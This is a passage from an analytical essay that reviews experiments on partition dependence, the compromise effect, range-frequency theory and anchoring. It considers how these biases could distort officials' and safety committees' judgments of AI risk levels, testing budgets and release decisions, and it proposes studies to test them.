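In their final study, Fox and Rottenstreich asked 144 people to make a choice instead of an estimate. Participants could take either a certain payment or a bet that General Motors' shares would rise more than any of the other 29 in the Dow Jones index. They were told that some of them, picked at random, would receive what they had chosen. Among those who saw the yes-or-no wording, 23% (about 17 people) took the bet, compared with 11% (about 8 people) of those who saw the which-one wording.

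Ding and Feldman did not replicate this result. They offered people a choice between $10 for certain and $50 if IBM's shares rose the most. With the yes-or-no wording, 21% took the bet, compared with 24% with the which-one wording. The difference was in the opposite direction from the original result and was not statistically significant, although the sample was large enough to detect an effect of the original size.

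Partition dependence may still affect what people do as well as what they estimate, despite this result. Ding and Feldman paid everyone a fixed fee, so their bet was hypothetical, unlike the original. The bet also used the same event as the one estimation question that failed to replicate. If the wording didn't change how likely people thought IBM was to win, there was no reason to expect it to change their bets.

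The bet was also a poor way to detect a small change in belief, because a change in someone's estimate affects a yes-or-no decision only if it crosses the point where they would switch. A bet that pays $50 is worth more on average than a certain $10 only if the chance of winning is above 20%. The median estimates for IBM were 10% with one wording and 5% with the other, so most people in both groups had good reason to refuse.

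The same is true of decisions about AI. An official might plan to draft emergency rules if the chance of the next model passing a threshold is above 25%. In the earlier example, this official would do nothing on the two-level scale, where the judged chance is 22%, but would start drafting on the scale with three upper levels, where it is 29.5%. An official who would act only above 50% would do nothing in either case.

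Decisions about how to divide something are more exposed to these effects, because even a small shift can change the amounts. Fox, Ratner and Lieb (2005), in *How subjective grouping of options influences choice and allocation*, found that people tend to spread money and choices across whatever groups they are shown. They did this when dividing money among beneficiaries, planning when to enjoy experiences, and choosing from a menu. Ding and Feldman describe one of the studies, in which people picked sweets from three bowls that held four kinds in total and tended to spread their choices across the bowls as well as the kinds.

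Attempts to replicate this work have had conflicting results. Li and Feldman successfully replicated three of the studies, and Ding and Feldman report that the effects were very large overall, with one small exception. Reichelson and colleagues (2017) ran the sweets experiment with children and adults and found no evidence that the bowls mattered. The evidence that grouping changes how people divide things up is still stronger than the evidence that it changes whether they take a bet.

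### Knowledge, experience and professionals

Fox and Clemen found that partition dependence was weaker among people who knew more about the subject. Fox and colleagues found that the effect on allocations was also weaker among people with more relevant experience and among those with stronger preferences.

*The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler*, a paper that models how people form probability judgments, offers an explanation. In this model, people start by assuming that all the classes are equally likely, then adjust as they draw examples from memory or imagination. In a simple version, the starting assumption counts for as much as one example per class. The weight on the evidence is then

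λ = n / (n + M)

where n is the number of examples and M is the number of classes. With two classes, five examples give a λ of 0.71, and 50 examples give 0.96. This fits experimental findings that the pull towards equal shares is stronger when people know less about a question, or are less confident of what they have learned about it.

On this account, partition dependence is a reasonable way to deal with scarce evidence, as long as the classes are a sensible starting point. But people seem to accept whichever list of classes they are given. Someone who starts from a probability of one half under one wording and one seventh under another will give two different answers to the same question.

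Experts in a subject and experts in probability can both still show some of this bias. When Fischhoff and colleagues repeated the fault-tree study with car mechanics who had about 15 years' experience on average, the mechanics were almost as insensitive to the missing causes as the students. Fox and Clemen found partition dependence among top experts in decision analysis, a field that includes advising people on how to estimate probabilities.

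Grouping can also influence hiring choices. Feng and colleagues (2020), whose work Ding and Feldman summarise, grouped job applicants by gender, nationality or university. People, including experienced human resources professionals, then selected a more varied set of candidates on whichever characteristic defined the groups. This isn't necessarily a mistake, since an employer may want variety, and the researchers proposed using grouping deliberately to make organisations more diverse.

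In the two studies in *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* (2009), people without special training gave a lower and an upper probability instead of a single figure, and both still depended on the classes they had in mind. But when the wording suggested the wrong set of classes, some people widened their range to cover the answers from both sets, which at least shows readers that they were unsure.

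### Where AI governance creates the conditions

None of these experiments involved AI risk levels, so they can only suggest where to expect the effect. It should be strongest when people have little evidence and someone else has written the list. Forecasting which level a future model will reach fits this description well, especially for legislators and journalists. Even specialists have few examples to draw on, because few models have reached the top levels. A safety committee deciding on a level after months of testing has much more evidence, so the number of levels should affect its judgment less.

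OpenAI's two schemes show how the choice of scale could change a probability estimate. For cybersecurity, High in the older scheme and Tier 2 in the newer one have largely the same definition. A forecaster using the older scheme might think of three classes (below High, High and Critical), two of which are High or above. The newer scheme has four classes (below Tier 1, and Tiers 1 to 3), two of which are Tier 2 or above. If the evidence-based probability is 10% and λ is 0.7, the forecaster would put the chance of reaching High at 27% and Tier 2 at 22%.

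The European Union's rule that one tier must always be empty could also shift forecasts. If OpenAI added a Tier 4 to comply, three of the five classes would be Tier 2 or above, and the same forecaster's answer would rise from 22% to 25%. A researcher could test these predictions by randomly assigning officials to one of the two scales and giving them all the same evidence about a model.

In surveys, an expert's answers to previous questions could also distort later ones. Prava, Clemen and colleagues (2016), in *Partition Dependence and Carryover Biases in Subjective Probability Assessment Surveys*, modeled how this carryover can combine with partition dependence when experts give probabilities online or in a workbook instead of in an interview. A survey that asked about one AI risk level after another would be open to both biases. Decision analysts have methods to reduce partition dependence,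 but a survey has to be designed to use them.

The other likely case is dividing up a testing budget. Suppose a manager has 100 days of expert testing to share among OpenAI's three areas, and believes that biology and chemistry together deserve 40 of them. With a λ of 0.7, the manager would give them 0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 33.3, or 38 days. If the framework listed biology and chemistry separately, they would be two areas out of four and get 0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 50, or 43 days. An equal split is reasonable for a manager who has no idea where the danger lies, but here an extra heading alone would move five days away from cybersecurity and AI self-improvement.

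## Experiments on the pull of the middle option

Partition dependence affects estimates and budgets, but safety committees and executives often have to pick one action from a short list. If the list includes an extreme option, such as halting development, the compromise effect may draw them towards the middle one. Most experiments on this effect concern shopping, but the ones closest to AI governance concern legal decisions.

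### Cameras, batteries and building land

Simonson and Tversky, in *Choice in Context* (1992), asked students to choose between Minolta cameras, using pictures, descriptions and prices from a real catalogue. The 106 people offered a $170 camera and a $240 one split evenly. Of another 115 people who could also choose a $470 model, 22% chose the cheapest camera, 57% the middle one and 21% the most expensive. Among those in the second group who chose one of the two cheaper cameras, 72% therefore chose the $240 model, compared with 50% in the first group.

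If each person had a fixed value for each camera, the $470 model should take buyers mainly from the $240 one, which it resembles more. Instead, the cheapest camera lost more than half its share and the middle one lost nothing. The firm result is the change in the two original cameras' shares relative to each other. The middle camera's share rose by only 7 points, which could easily be chance in groups this size.

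The effect remained when Simonson and Tversky ran the study again and first showed everyone the same five cameras, including all three from the original test. They added this step to check whether shoppers had learned something about cameras from the longer list.

They also describe an experiment with calculator batteries, in which longer-lasting batteries were more likely to corrode. When people chose between a 12-hour battery and a 14-hour one, 43% chose the 14-hour battery. That share rose to 60% when the list also showed an unavailable 16-hour battery, and fell to 34% when it showed an unavailable 10-hour battery instead.

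Guthrie (*Panacea or Pandora's Box?*, 2003) found the effect among first-year law students, who imagined advising a company that wanted land for student flats. One plot was seven miles from campus and cost $150,000, and another was one mile away and cost $250,000. Some students could also recommend a third plot, half a mile away, for $580,000. Few did, but adding it made the $250,000 plot much more popular.

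The table shows how often people chose the option that became the middle one, counting only those who chose one of the two original options.

| Choice | Option that became the middle one | Added extreme | Share without the extreme | Share with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras | $240 model | $470 model | 50% | 72% |
| Batteries | 14-hour battery | 16-hour battery, unavailable | 43% | 60% |
| Building land | Plot one mile away | Plot half a mile away | 56% | 84% |
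| Cassette players | $65 model | $150 model | 55% | 84% |
| Cassette players | $65 model | $40 model | 40% | 53% |

These shifts are large, except for the last, which was not statistically significant. But in every row the two original options were nearly tied, so many people may have had only a weak preference. Adding an extreme option should matter less to a safety committee that already has strong evidence for one action.

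### Why the middle attracts

Simonson and Tversky attribute the effect to extremeness aversion. They suggest that people compare the options with one another and give an option's disadvantages more weight than its advantages. The middle option has only small disadvantages, while each extreme has a large one.

A small calculation shows how this works. Suppose an executive scores general release 2 for speed and 0 for safety, release with safeguards 1 for each, and a halt 0 for speed and 2 for safety. Each point of disadvantage counts double. If only the two kinds of release are on the list, each is one point better on one measure and one point worse on the other. Each therefore scores 1 − 2 = −1, a tie. With a halt on the list, the executive makes two comparisons for each option:

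- General release: (1 − 2) + (2 − 4) = −3
- Release with safeguards: (1 − 2) + (1 − 2) = −2
- Halt: (1 − 2) + (2 − 4) = −3

Release with safeguards now has the highest score, although the executive has learned nothing new about the model. If advantages and disadvantages counted equally, all three options would score 0.

Simonson, in *Choice Based on Reasons* (1989), proposed instead that people who are unsure what they prefer choose the option with the best reasons behind it, and that a middle option is easy to justify. If this is right, the pull of the middle option could be strong in AI companies and government offices, where people have to defend their decisions to others. An official who recommends release with safeguards has an answer both for critics who wanted a halt and for critics who wanted no restrictions.

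People may also reasonably treat the list as information, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the effect persisted when everyone had seen the same five cameras.

A middle option doesn't always take share equally from the options on either side. Given only the $40 and $150 cassette players, people split 51% to 49%. With the $65 model added, the cheapest player's share fell to 9%, while the most expensive kept 43%. Simonson and Tversky call this pattern polarization. They found it in several choices between quality and price, and speculate that buyers see quality as the goal and price as only a means to it.

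This matters for predictions about AI because decision-makers may disagree about the goal. Suppose a committee is divided between general release and a halt, and someone proposes release with safeguards. If members see safety as the goal and speed as secondary, the proposal should take support mainly from general release. If they care most about speed, it should take support mainly from the halt, and could make the committee less cautious even though it sounds like a concession to caution.

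### Legal decisions

*Context-Dependence in Legal Decision Making* (Kelman, Rottenstreich and Tversky, 1996) reported five experiments on legal choices. They found both the compromise effect and a contrast effect, in which people rate an option more favourably when a similar but clearly worse one appears beside it.

*Salience Theory of Judicial Decisions* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer, 2013) describes a contrast experiment in which students advised a professor who believed that her university had denied her tenure because she was a woman. They chose between two settlement offers. In the first, the university would adopt an affirmative action plan but pay nothing and admit no wrongdoing. In the second, it would admit wrongdoing and pay her $45,000. Half the students chose the second offer. Another group also saw a third offer, in which the university would admit wrongdoing and give $35,000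 to her favourite charity. This was worse than the second offer, because she could take the $45,000, donate $35,000 and keep $10,000. In this group, about three quarters chose the second offer (76% according to Bordalo and colleagues, 74% according to Guthrie).

Bordalo and colleagues suggest that the smaller payment made the larger one stand out. Whatever the cause, the person who writes the list can also use the contrast effect to influence the decision. An AI executive who wants a release with particular safeguards could list it next to one that costs as much but protects less.

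A criminal jury's choice between more and less serious offences is more like the choice between AI risk levels. *Latitude and Severity of Sentencing Options, Race of the Victim* discusses the trial over a killing at the Algiers Motel in Detroit. Despite objections from both sides, the judge refused to let the jury consider second-degree murder or manslaughter, and the jury acquitted the defendant. Many lawyers blamed the acquittal on the missing middle verdicts. In an experiment by Neil Vidmar, 54% of simulated jurors acquitted when the only other verdict was first-degree murder, but only 8% acquitted when they could also choose lesser offences.

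Vidmar's result isn't good evidence of a bias. A juror who believes the defendant committed manslaughter has no accurate verdict to give if the only charge is first-degree murder, and may properly acquit. Adding a manslaughter charge lets that juror say what they already believed. To isolate the compromise effect, an experimenter would need to add a more serious charge that hardly anyone thinks the evidence supports, and see whether more jurors then convict on the charge below it.

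The result shows a danger in offering too few options. If an AI company's only choices are unrestricted release and a complete halt, executives who find a halt excessive may choose release even when they think the model needs safeguards. A middle option can therefore improve decisions, even if some people choose it only because it is in the middle.

Lesser charges also seem to affect group decisions. In *Effects of Reasonable Doubt Definition and Inclusion of a Lesser Charge* (Devine, 1999), 49 mock juries read an edited transcript of a real murder trial and deliberated to a unanimous verdict. The juries that could convict on a lesser charge returned more convictions overall.

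### Risky choices, bargaining and professionals

Beauchamp, Benjamin and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring and controlling for the compromise effect when estimating risk preference parameters*, tested whether the middle of a list affects how much risk people appear willing to take. They gave 550 participants ordered lists of choices between lotteries, in which one side became steadily more attractive. The row where a person switched sides indicated their attitude to risk. The researchers varied which choices were in the middle, and this changed their estimates of people's attitudes to risk when they analysed the answers without allowing for it.

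They then added a penalty to their statistical model that grew the further a person's switching point was from the middle of the list. This made the estimates stable, and the penalty was large enough to matter economically.

This experiment may be more relevant to AI than the camera study, because governments and companies also have to decide how much risk to accept. Suppose a regulator asks two groups of officials how high the yearly risk of catastrophe must be before a developer has to halt. The first group chooses from answers between 0.001% and 0.1%, with 0.01% in the middle, and the second from answers between 0.1% and 10%, with 1% in the middle. If officials are drawn to the middle, the second group will tolerate far more risk. Some of the difference could be reasonable, since officials may think the regulator chose a sensible range, but the regulator would be wrong to treat either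 group's answers as its settled view.

AI decisions also involve negotiation, for example between a company's safety staff and its product managers. In *The Attraction and Compromise Effects in Bargaining*, Galeotti, Montero and Poulsen (2021) had pairs of people negotiate over two or three possible contracts that set how much money each person would get. If they failed to agree, both got nothing. Pairs were more likely to agree on a contract when adding a third turned it into a compromise, but this effect was harder to observe when an equal split was available. The researchers interpret this to mean that being in the middle matters mainly when the payments don't make one contract an obvious choice.

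A clear trigger might protect a safety committee in a similar way. If a framework requires a halt for any model at the top level, the halt already stands out, and the committee has less reason to look for a compromise. If the framework requires only "appropriate measures", the committee can easily agree on a response from the middle of the list.

Experience may not protect people from these effects, but there is less evidence on professionals. Simonson and Tversky repeated several of their problems with business executives, although most of their participants were students. Guthrie cites Redelmeier and Shafir's (1995) studies of medical and legislative decisions, which found that adding a third option could shift people's preference between the first two by making the choice harder, even when people didn't choose the third. This differs from the related compromise effect because the shift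 came from the difficulty of the choice, not the attraction of the middle option.

Mark Schweizer's 2005 survey of 415 Swiss judges examined ten biases. According to GBS Schweiz's *Cognitive biases in the law*, one was a contrast effect, in which people accept a strict law more readily if someone mentions an even stricter one. The summary gives no figure for how strongly the judges showed this effect.

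Bordalo and colleagues consider the objection that real judges have more training, time and motivation than people in experiments. They reply that real cases are also far more complicated, which gives irrelevant details more chances to attract attention, so experiments may understate the problem. The same argument could plausibly apply to an official reading a 200-page evaluation report, but only a test with such officials and reports could settle it.

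### Assigning a level

The compromise effect concerns preferences, such as a choice between release and a halt. Someone who rates a model as High is describing it, and range–frequency theory is more relevant to descriptions. The psychologist Allen Parducci developed this theory in the 1960s from experiments on how people sort things, such as squares of different sizes, into categories.

The theory combines two tendencies. People divide the range between the mildest and most extreme cases they have in mind into equal parts, one for each category. They also try to use each category equally often. The resulting judgment is a weighted average:

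J = w × R + (1 − w) × F

R is the case's position in the range, from 0 for the mildest case to 1 for the most extreme. F is its position in the ranking, also from 0 to 1. The weight w is typically about 0.5. With two categories, people put a case in the upper one if J is above 1/2. With three, the dividing points are 1/3 and 2/3.

On this theory, the risk level a rater gives a model depends partly on which other models the rater is thinking about. A moderately dangerous model will seem more dangerous among mostly harmless ones, because it ranks near the top. The level also depends on how many categories the scale has, even if the models being compared stay the same.

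Written definitions should limit both influences. OpenAI defines High by what a model can do, so in principle a committee could rate every model High, or none of them. But people have to interpret the definitions, and *Contrasting Guilty Minds*, a study of American jury instructions, suggests that the other categories on a list can affect how they do so. Jurors' understanding of "knowingly" and "recklessly" depended on which other mental states the instructions mentioned. Readers might likewise interpret OpenAI's phrase "significantly increases" differently when a more serious level is listed above it.

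People don't always spread their ratings across the whole scale. In a 1978 gambling experiment by Marsh and Parducci, players could win up to $200 or lose up to $100. They rated the largest win "very, very satisfying" but the largest loss only "moderately dissatisfying". They seem to have kept the worst ratings for larger losses that never occurred. People rating AI risk might similarly leave the top level unused if its name suggests something worse than any model they have seen.

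### What adding a level above High would do

Suppose a framework has two levels, "below High" and "High", and the developer adds "Critical" above them without changing the definition of High. The predicted effect depends on whether people are choosing actions or rating models.

If a High rating requires safeguards and a Critical rating requires a halt, then adding the Critical tier changes the options. Without it, they are unrestricted release and release with safeguards. With it, a halt is also possible, and release with safeguards becomes the middle option. The compromise effect predicts that, among people who choose to release, a larger share will then choose to do so with safeguards.

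A researcher could test this by giving officials the same evidence about a model and randomly deciding whether a halt appears among their options. The result would count against the prediction if, among officials who chose to release the model, adding the halt did not raise the share who chose safeguards over unrestricted release. A study would need about 75 such people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift as large as the one for cameras. It would need about 320 in each group to have the same chance of detecting a shift half as large, so a null result from 20 officials would be weak evidence against the prediction.

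The prediction applies only if the new level adds an action to the list. The tiers in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* have no separate actions, so adding another tier there wouldn't create a new middle action. It is less clear whether the prediction applies to the empty tier that the European Union's Code of Practice requires. If a developer attaches a halt to that tier, officials will see an extreme action that they can't yet use, rather like the unavailable battery.

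Suppose 11 models have danger scores of 0, 4, 8, 12, 18, 24, 32, 40, 50, 75 and 100. The table shows the ratings that range–frequency theory predicts for four of them when w in its formula is 0.5.

| Danger score | R | F | J | Level with two levels | Level with three levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0.24 | 0.5 | 0.37 | Below High | High |
| 32 | 0.32 | 0.6 | 0.46 | Below High | High |
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.8 | 0.65 | High | High |
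| 75 | 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.83 | High | Critical |

Adding Critical raises the number of models rated High or above from four to six. The models that score 24 and 32 move up to High although they have not changed. In effect, the new top level lowers the threshold for High.

This assumes that raters think only about the same 11 models. A description of the Critical level might make them imagine a far more dangerous model. If they imagine one with a score of 200, the range doubles, which halves every real model's R. The model that scores 32 still moves up to High, but the one that scores 24 stays below High, and the one that scores 75 is High instead of Critical. A frightening enough description could cancel the effect or reverse it.

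To test the prediction, a researcher could ask two groups to rate the same models, one using two levels and the other three, with the same definition of High. If the share of models rated High or above were no higher in the three-level group, this would count against the prediction, unless the extra level had made people think of more extreme models. To check for that, the researcher could show both groups the same description of an extremely dangerous model before they began.

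A rise wouldn't confirm range–frequency theory, because partition dependence also predicts that adding a level above High will make "High or above" seem more likely. A better test would keep the levels fixed and change the other models in the set. If people gave a model the same rating among mostly harmless models as among mostly dangerous ones, either range–frequency theory would be wrong about AI risk levels or the written definitions would be precise enough to overcome the effect it predicts.

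Testing how people handle the most dangerous models would help to separate the effect on actions from the effect on ratings. Range–frequency theory predicts that raters will call some of these models Critical, the new level. The compromise effect would make people reluctant to choose a halt, because it is the most extreme action. A committee subject to both effects might therefore rate a model Critical and then look for a reason to release it with safeguards.

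## Experiments on anchoring by earlier numbers and labels

Before a safety committee judges a new model, its members have usually seen the previous model's level, the score that counts as a warning on each test, and perhaps a label that staff have suggested. Anchoring experiments test whether people's later estimates shift towards numbers they have already seen.

In the standard design, people say whether an unknown quantity is above or below a given number, the anchor, and then estimate the quantity. *Anchoring effect*, by Mussweiler, Englich and Strack, describes the best-known example, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1974. People saw a wheel of fortune land on 10 or 65. They said whether African countries made up more or less than that percentage of the United Nations, then estimated the actual percentage. The average estimate was 25% for people who saw 10 and 45% for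 those who saw 65.

The anchoring index, which Jacowitz and Kahneman (1995), in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, developed, compares the gap between the estimates with the gap between the anchors:

anchoring index = (typical estimate after high anchor − typical estimate after low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

Researchers normally use the median as the typical estimate. An index of 0 means the anchors made no difference, and an index of 1 means the estimates were as far apart as the anchors. For the United Nations question, using the averages, the index is (45 − 25) / (65 − 10), or 0.36.

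Researchers can also measure the effect of a single anchor by comparing the estimates of people who saw it with those of people who saw no anchor. Suppose officials who see no anchor put the chance that a model will pass a threshold at 20%, while those who first see the figure 60% put it at 32%. The second group's estimate is 12 points higher, out of the 40 points between 20% and 60%, so the index is 0.3.

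### Two explanations

Tversky and Kahneman attributed the effect to insufficient adjustment. Someone who has just seen 65% knows it is too high and works downwards, while someone who starts at 10% works upwards. Both stop too soon, at the first figure that seems plausible.

Mussweiler and Strack proposed selective retrieval instead. People compare a quantity with an anchor by considering whether the anchor could be right, which brings supporting evidence to mind. That evidence is still easy to recall when they make their estimate. On this account, a committee member who is asked whether a model is High would first recall its most alarming test results.

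The explanation for anchoring matters because it suggests which remedies should work, but neither account has held up well. In *Playing dice with criminal sentences* (2006), Englich, Mussweiler and Strack found that lawyers who had seen a high sentencing demand recognised incriminating words faster, as selective retrieval predicts. But in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* (2025), Röseler, Incerti and colleagues consider the selective-retrieval account refuted by later failed replications.

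They also tested insufficient adjustment, which implies that people with less time should stay closer to the anchor. In four preregistered studies with 898 people, they found no such effect. In one study, people estimated the lengths of rivers. Those with a time limit took about half as long as the others, but the anchors did not affect them significantly more. The participants with a time limit also didn't report feeling more hurried, so the limit may have been too mild to test the idea.

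*A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, a preregistered experiment with 1,968 people, found that anchors had more influence on people who were also doing another mentally demanding task. Overall, the results fit adjustment better than selective retrieval as an explanation of anchoring.

### Judges, lawyers and estate agents

Anchoring affects experienced professionals too, which makes it more relevant to AI governance. *Blind or Biased?* (Englich, 2006) describes an experiment by Englich, Mussweiler and Strack on judges and prosecutors with an average of 13 years' experience. Participants read a fictional case about a woman who had shoplifted for the twelfth time, the relevant law, and a prosecutor's demand for either three or nine months on probation. The researchers told them that the demand was a random number, but they still gave longer sentences after the higher demand.

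In case some of the earlier participants hadn't believed the instructions, the researchers had a group of junior lawyers produce the demand by throwing dice loaded to give three or nine. Most of these lawyers (79%) said afterwards that the number was irrelevant to their decision, but it influenced their sentences too. Kahneman's retelling, quoted on Quotewise, gives the average sentences as five and eight months, for an index of 0.5. He describes the dice-throwers as judges with more than 15 years' experience, but according to Englich they were junior lawyers.

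These experiments had only about 40 to 50 participants each. Experienced judges did take part in another study, in which a computer science student played the prosecutor. According to Mussweiler and colleagues, judges who considered a demand of 34 months gave sentences almost eight months longer than those who considered a demand of 12 months, an anchoring index of about 0.36. Law students showed a similar effect. In related studies, experts in criminal law felt more certain of their decisions than other lawyers, but their certainty was unrelated to how much the anchor swayed them.

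Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale (1987) found anchoring among estate agents. They gave agents a ten-page booklet with all the information needed to value a house, including its listing price. When they changed only that price, for example from $65,900 to $83,900, the agents' valuations moved towards it. For a more expensive house, agents who saw the highest listing price, $149,900, gave an average valuation of $128,754, according to EdgeProp. A later study, *Real estate list price anchoring and cognitive ability*, reported an anchoring index of 0.67 for agents.

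The broadest evidence on legal decisions comes from *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making* (Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues, 2021), which combined 29 studies with 8,549 participants. It measured effects with Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals' answers vary. At a d of 0.8, the average person in one group gives a higher answer than about 79% of people in the other.

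| Comparison | Effect (d) | After correction for publication bias | Legal professionals | Laypeople |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor against no anchor | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| High anchor against low anchor | 0.91 | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.94 |

The correction is for publication bias, the tendency of journals and researchers to publish striking results and leave weak ones unpublished. Bystranowski and colleagues estimated that 14 results were missing from each set of comparisons, and that including them would cut the average effect by about a third. These estimates are rough because the method works poorly when the true effect varies between studies, as it did here.

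Professionals anchored slightly less than laypeople in both comparisons, but neither difference was statistically significant. The professional group included some law students. The results give little reason to expect AI company executives to be immune to anchoring, although none of the participants was judging a technology.

Knowledge of the subject may protect against anchoring more than professional status does. *What have I just done?* describes a study of German shoppers before and after the introduction of the euro. Before the change, anchors affected their price estimates more in euros than in marks. Several months after it, when they had got used to the euro, anchors affected their estimates more in marks. Nearly everyone is unfamiliar with probabilities of an AI catastrophe, and estimates of extinction risk also shift with the example odds in the question.

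### Random numbers and informative ones

Anchoring has replicated better in large studies than many findings in psychology. *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (Klein, Ratliff and colleagues) repeated 13 effects, including anchoring, with 6,344 people in 36 samples. *Ok Google*, a later study that reused its materials, confirms that the anchoring effect replicated and gives an example of the questions. In that example, people estimated how many babies are born in the United States each day after seeing either 100 or 50,000, and their estimates moved towards the number they had seen.

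*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 results, found an average effect of 0.83 on a scale almost identical to Cohen's d. The effect remained large after the researchers allowed for extensive publication bias. But the effect was weaker, and perhaps absent, when the anchor was a random number or one that people had merely come across beforehand. The meta-analysis also found that anchors had less influence when they carried less information about the answer. Englich's review reported that numbers flashed too quickly for people to notice could act as anchors, but two large replications found no sign of this, according to FORRT's *Subliminal anchoring*.

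The legal studies show a smaller difference between irrelevant and relevant numbers, with average effects of 0.52 and 0.59 compared with no anchor. The effects may be so close because the irrelevant group included numbers that could still have seemed meaningful, such as an award on a television court show.

If informative anchors have more influence, some of what researchers call anchoring is probably sensible. A listing price usually reflects what a seller and their agent know about a house and the local market. Northcraft and Neale's agents had no reason to think that researchers had changed it, so we can't tell from the index of 0.67 how much of the listing price's influence was a mistake. In the dice experiment, the right index was zero, so any influence the dice had was a mistake.

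Like a listing price, and unlike a throw of the dice, a previous model's level is relevant evidence. If a developer's last model was rated High, its next one probably will be too, so a committee has good reason to give the earlier level some weight. The bias is only the weight beyond what the evidence justifies, so a researcher needs to know how much is justified to measure it.

One way is to invent a developer. Participants learn that 80% of its models that followed a High model were High themselves, compared with 20% of those that followed a model below High. Next, they see a test result that is three times as likely for a model below High as for a High one, whatever the predecessor was. The researcher randomly decides whether the predecessor they read about was High. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, then gives the correct answers:

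- **High predecessor:** the odds that the new model is High fall from 4 to 1 to 4 to 3, a probability of 57%.
- **Predecessor below High:** the odds fall from 1 to 4 to 1 to 12, a probability of 8%.

The evidence therefore justifies a gap of 49 percentage points. If participants' answers averaged 75% and 12%, the gap would be 63 points, which is 14 too many.

That excess might come from people giving too little weight to test results of any kind, rather than from anchoring. To check, the researcher could show another group the same percentages but attach them to an earlier test result instead of a predecessor's level. If the gap were just as wide, the predecessor's level would have no special effect. A further group could draw a level out of a hat before judging the model. For them the correct gap would be zero, as it was for the lawyers with the dice.

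### Three anchors in an evaluation report

An evaluation report can contain at least three possible anchors: the pass mark for a test, the previous model's level, and a label proposed by staff. The table pairs each with the most similar kind of anchor in Bystranowski and colleagues' analysis. The brackets contain 95% confidence intervals, the ranges of effects that fit the data reasonably well.

| Anchor in the report | Legal parallel | Effect against no anchor (d) | Effect of high against low (d) |
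|---|---|---|---|
| Pass mark of a test | Legal cap on damages | 0.99 (0.11 to 1.87) | Not available |
| Previous model's level | Relevant anchors, such as awards in similar cases | 0.59 (0.34 to 0.84) | 0.65 (−2.76 to 4.06) |
| Label proposed by staff | Sentence demanded by a prosecutor | 0.51 (−1.64 to 2.65) | 0.79 (0.40 to 1.17) |

Developers such as OpenAI set warning scores, or pass marks, before testing. Someone who reads that a model scored 42% against a pass mark of 60% has compared a value with a given number, as people do in the standard anchoring experiment. The report gives the score, but the reader may still have to guess how well the model would do with better tools, and they might guess higher if the pass mark was 80% than if it was 60%.

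Caps on damages are a reasonable parallel because they are also official limits set before the case. Englich notes that caps, which are meant to restrain awards, have increased them in some experiments. The parallel is loose, however, because a model can score above the pass mark, while a court can't award more than the cap. The estimate in the table also comes from only five comparisons, so the true effect could be small.

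The legal evidence can't show whether a committee influenced by the previous model's level is biased or sensible, because courts are supposed to consider awards in similar cases, just as a committee should consider a similar model. The table's group of relevant anchors also includes the caps on damages, so the first two rows overlap.

The label proposed by staff has the closest experimental parallel, a prosecutor's demand, because staff and prosecutors both study a case and propose an outcome for someone else to decide. Researchers have also tested this anchor on legal professionals who knew the demands were random, so sensible deference to an expert can't explain those results. In the table, the comparison of high and low demands is fairly precise, but the comparison with no demand is too uncertain to be useful.

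Real staff proposals deserve more weight than the dice did. Prosecutors argue for one side, but safety staff should be trying to get the level right and may know more about the model than the committee does. So a committee that usually agrees with its staff isn't necessarily anchored. Similarly, real court files show that judges' sentences follow prosecutors' demands, but this is weak evidence of bias because prosecutors presumably ask for longer sentences in worse cases.

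An early label could also influence people whose job is to challenge it. Englich describes an experiment in which defence lawyers recommended a sentence after seeing a prosecutor demand either 12 or 34 months. Those who saw the higher demand recommended longer sentences, though none said they had tried to accommodate the prosecutor. Another group, acting as judges, then saw both the prosecutor's demand and the defence's recommendation. The demand affected their sentences mainly through the defence lawyers' recommendations. An internal reviewer at an AI company who reads the label staff assigned before writing a second opinion might pass on its influence in the same way.

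It is less certain that labels anchor people as numbers do. In nearly all of this research, people give a figure, such as months in prison, while a committee may only decide whether a model is High. Röseler and colleagues found no anchoring effect when people chose between two answers instead of giving a number. Participants had to quickly judge whether a grid contained more of one letter than another, which is very different from weighing months of evidence. Still, the result suggests that anchors could affect a committee's risk estimates more than its final choice of level.

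### Remedies tested on anchoring

Telling people about anchoring doesn't seem to protect them. Mussweiler and colleagues cite experiments by Timothy Wilson and others in which warnings didn't reduce the effect, even when they explained which way the anchor would pull. Offering a prize for the best estimate didn't reduce it either. A replication listed in FORRT's *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic* also found that warnings didn't help when people started from a number they had thought of themselves. The evidence on rewards is mixed. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* found weaker anchoring in studies that used rewards, but the metastudy, which assigned rewards at random, found little or no effect. Putting a page break between the anchor and the estimate also did little, so moving a staff label to an earlier page of a report probably wouldn't be enough.

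Interventions designed to counter anchoring reduced it in both the metastudy and the meta-analysis. In a well-known one, called considering the opposite, people list reasons why the anchor might be wrong. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000) tried this with car experts valuing a used car, and the anchor had less influence on those who had listed reasons against it. The idea came from the selective retrieval account, but it could be useful even if that account is wrong, because people who have written down evidence on both sides have more to base an estimate on.

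The committee would probably have to produce the counterarguments itself. In an experiment that Englich reports, judges could tell strong defence arguments from weak ones, but the prosecutor influenced their sentences just as much whichever they read. A well-argued dissent in an appendix might have little effect on members who only read it.

Adding a second number that pulls the other way is a less reliable way to weaken an anchor. In Bystranowski and colleagues' comparisons of an anchor with no anchor, the main anchor's effect was 0.63 when it stood alone and 0.40 when there was a competing number. In their comparisons of high and low anchors, the effect was larger with a competing number, although that difference could easily be due to chance.

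Changing the order may not help either. Englich reports that a prosecutor's demand had no effect on sentences when the defence's figure came first. But *Combined anchoring* (2021), a preregistered experiment with 475 German law students, found that both figures influenced sentences whichever came first. A committee that hears from a sceptic before staff could be anchored by both.

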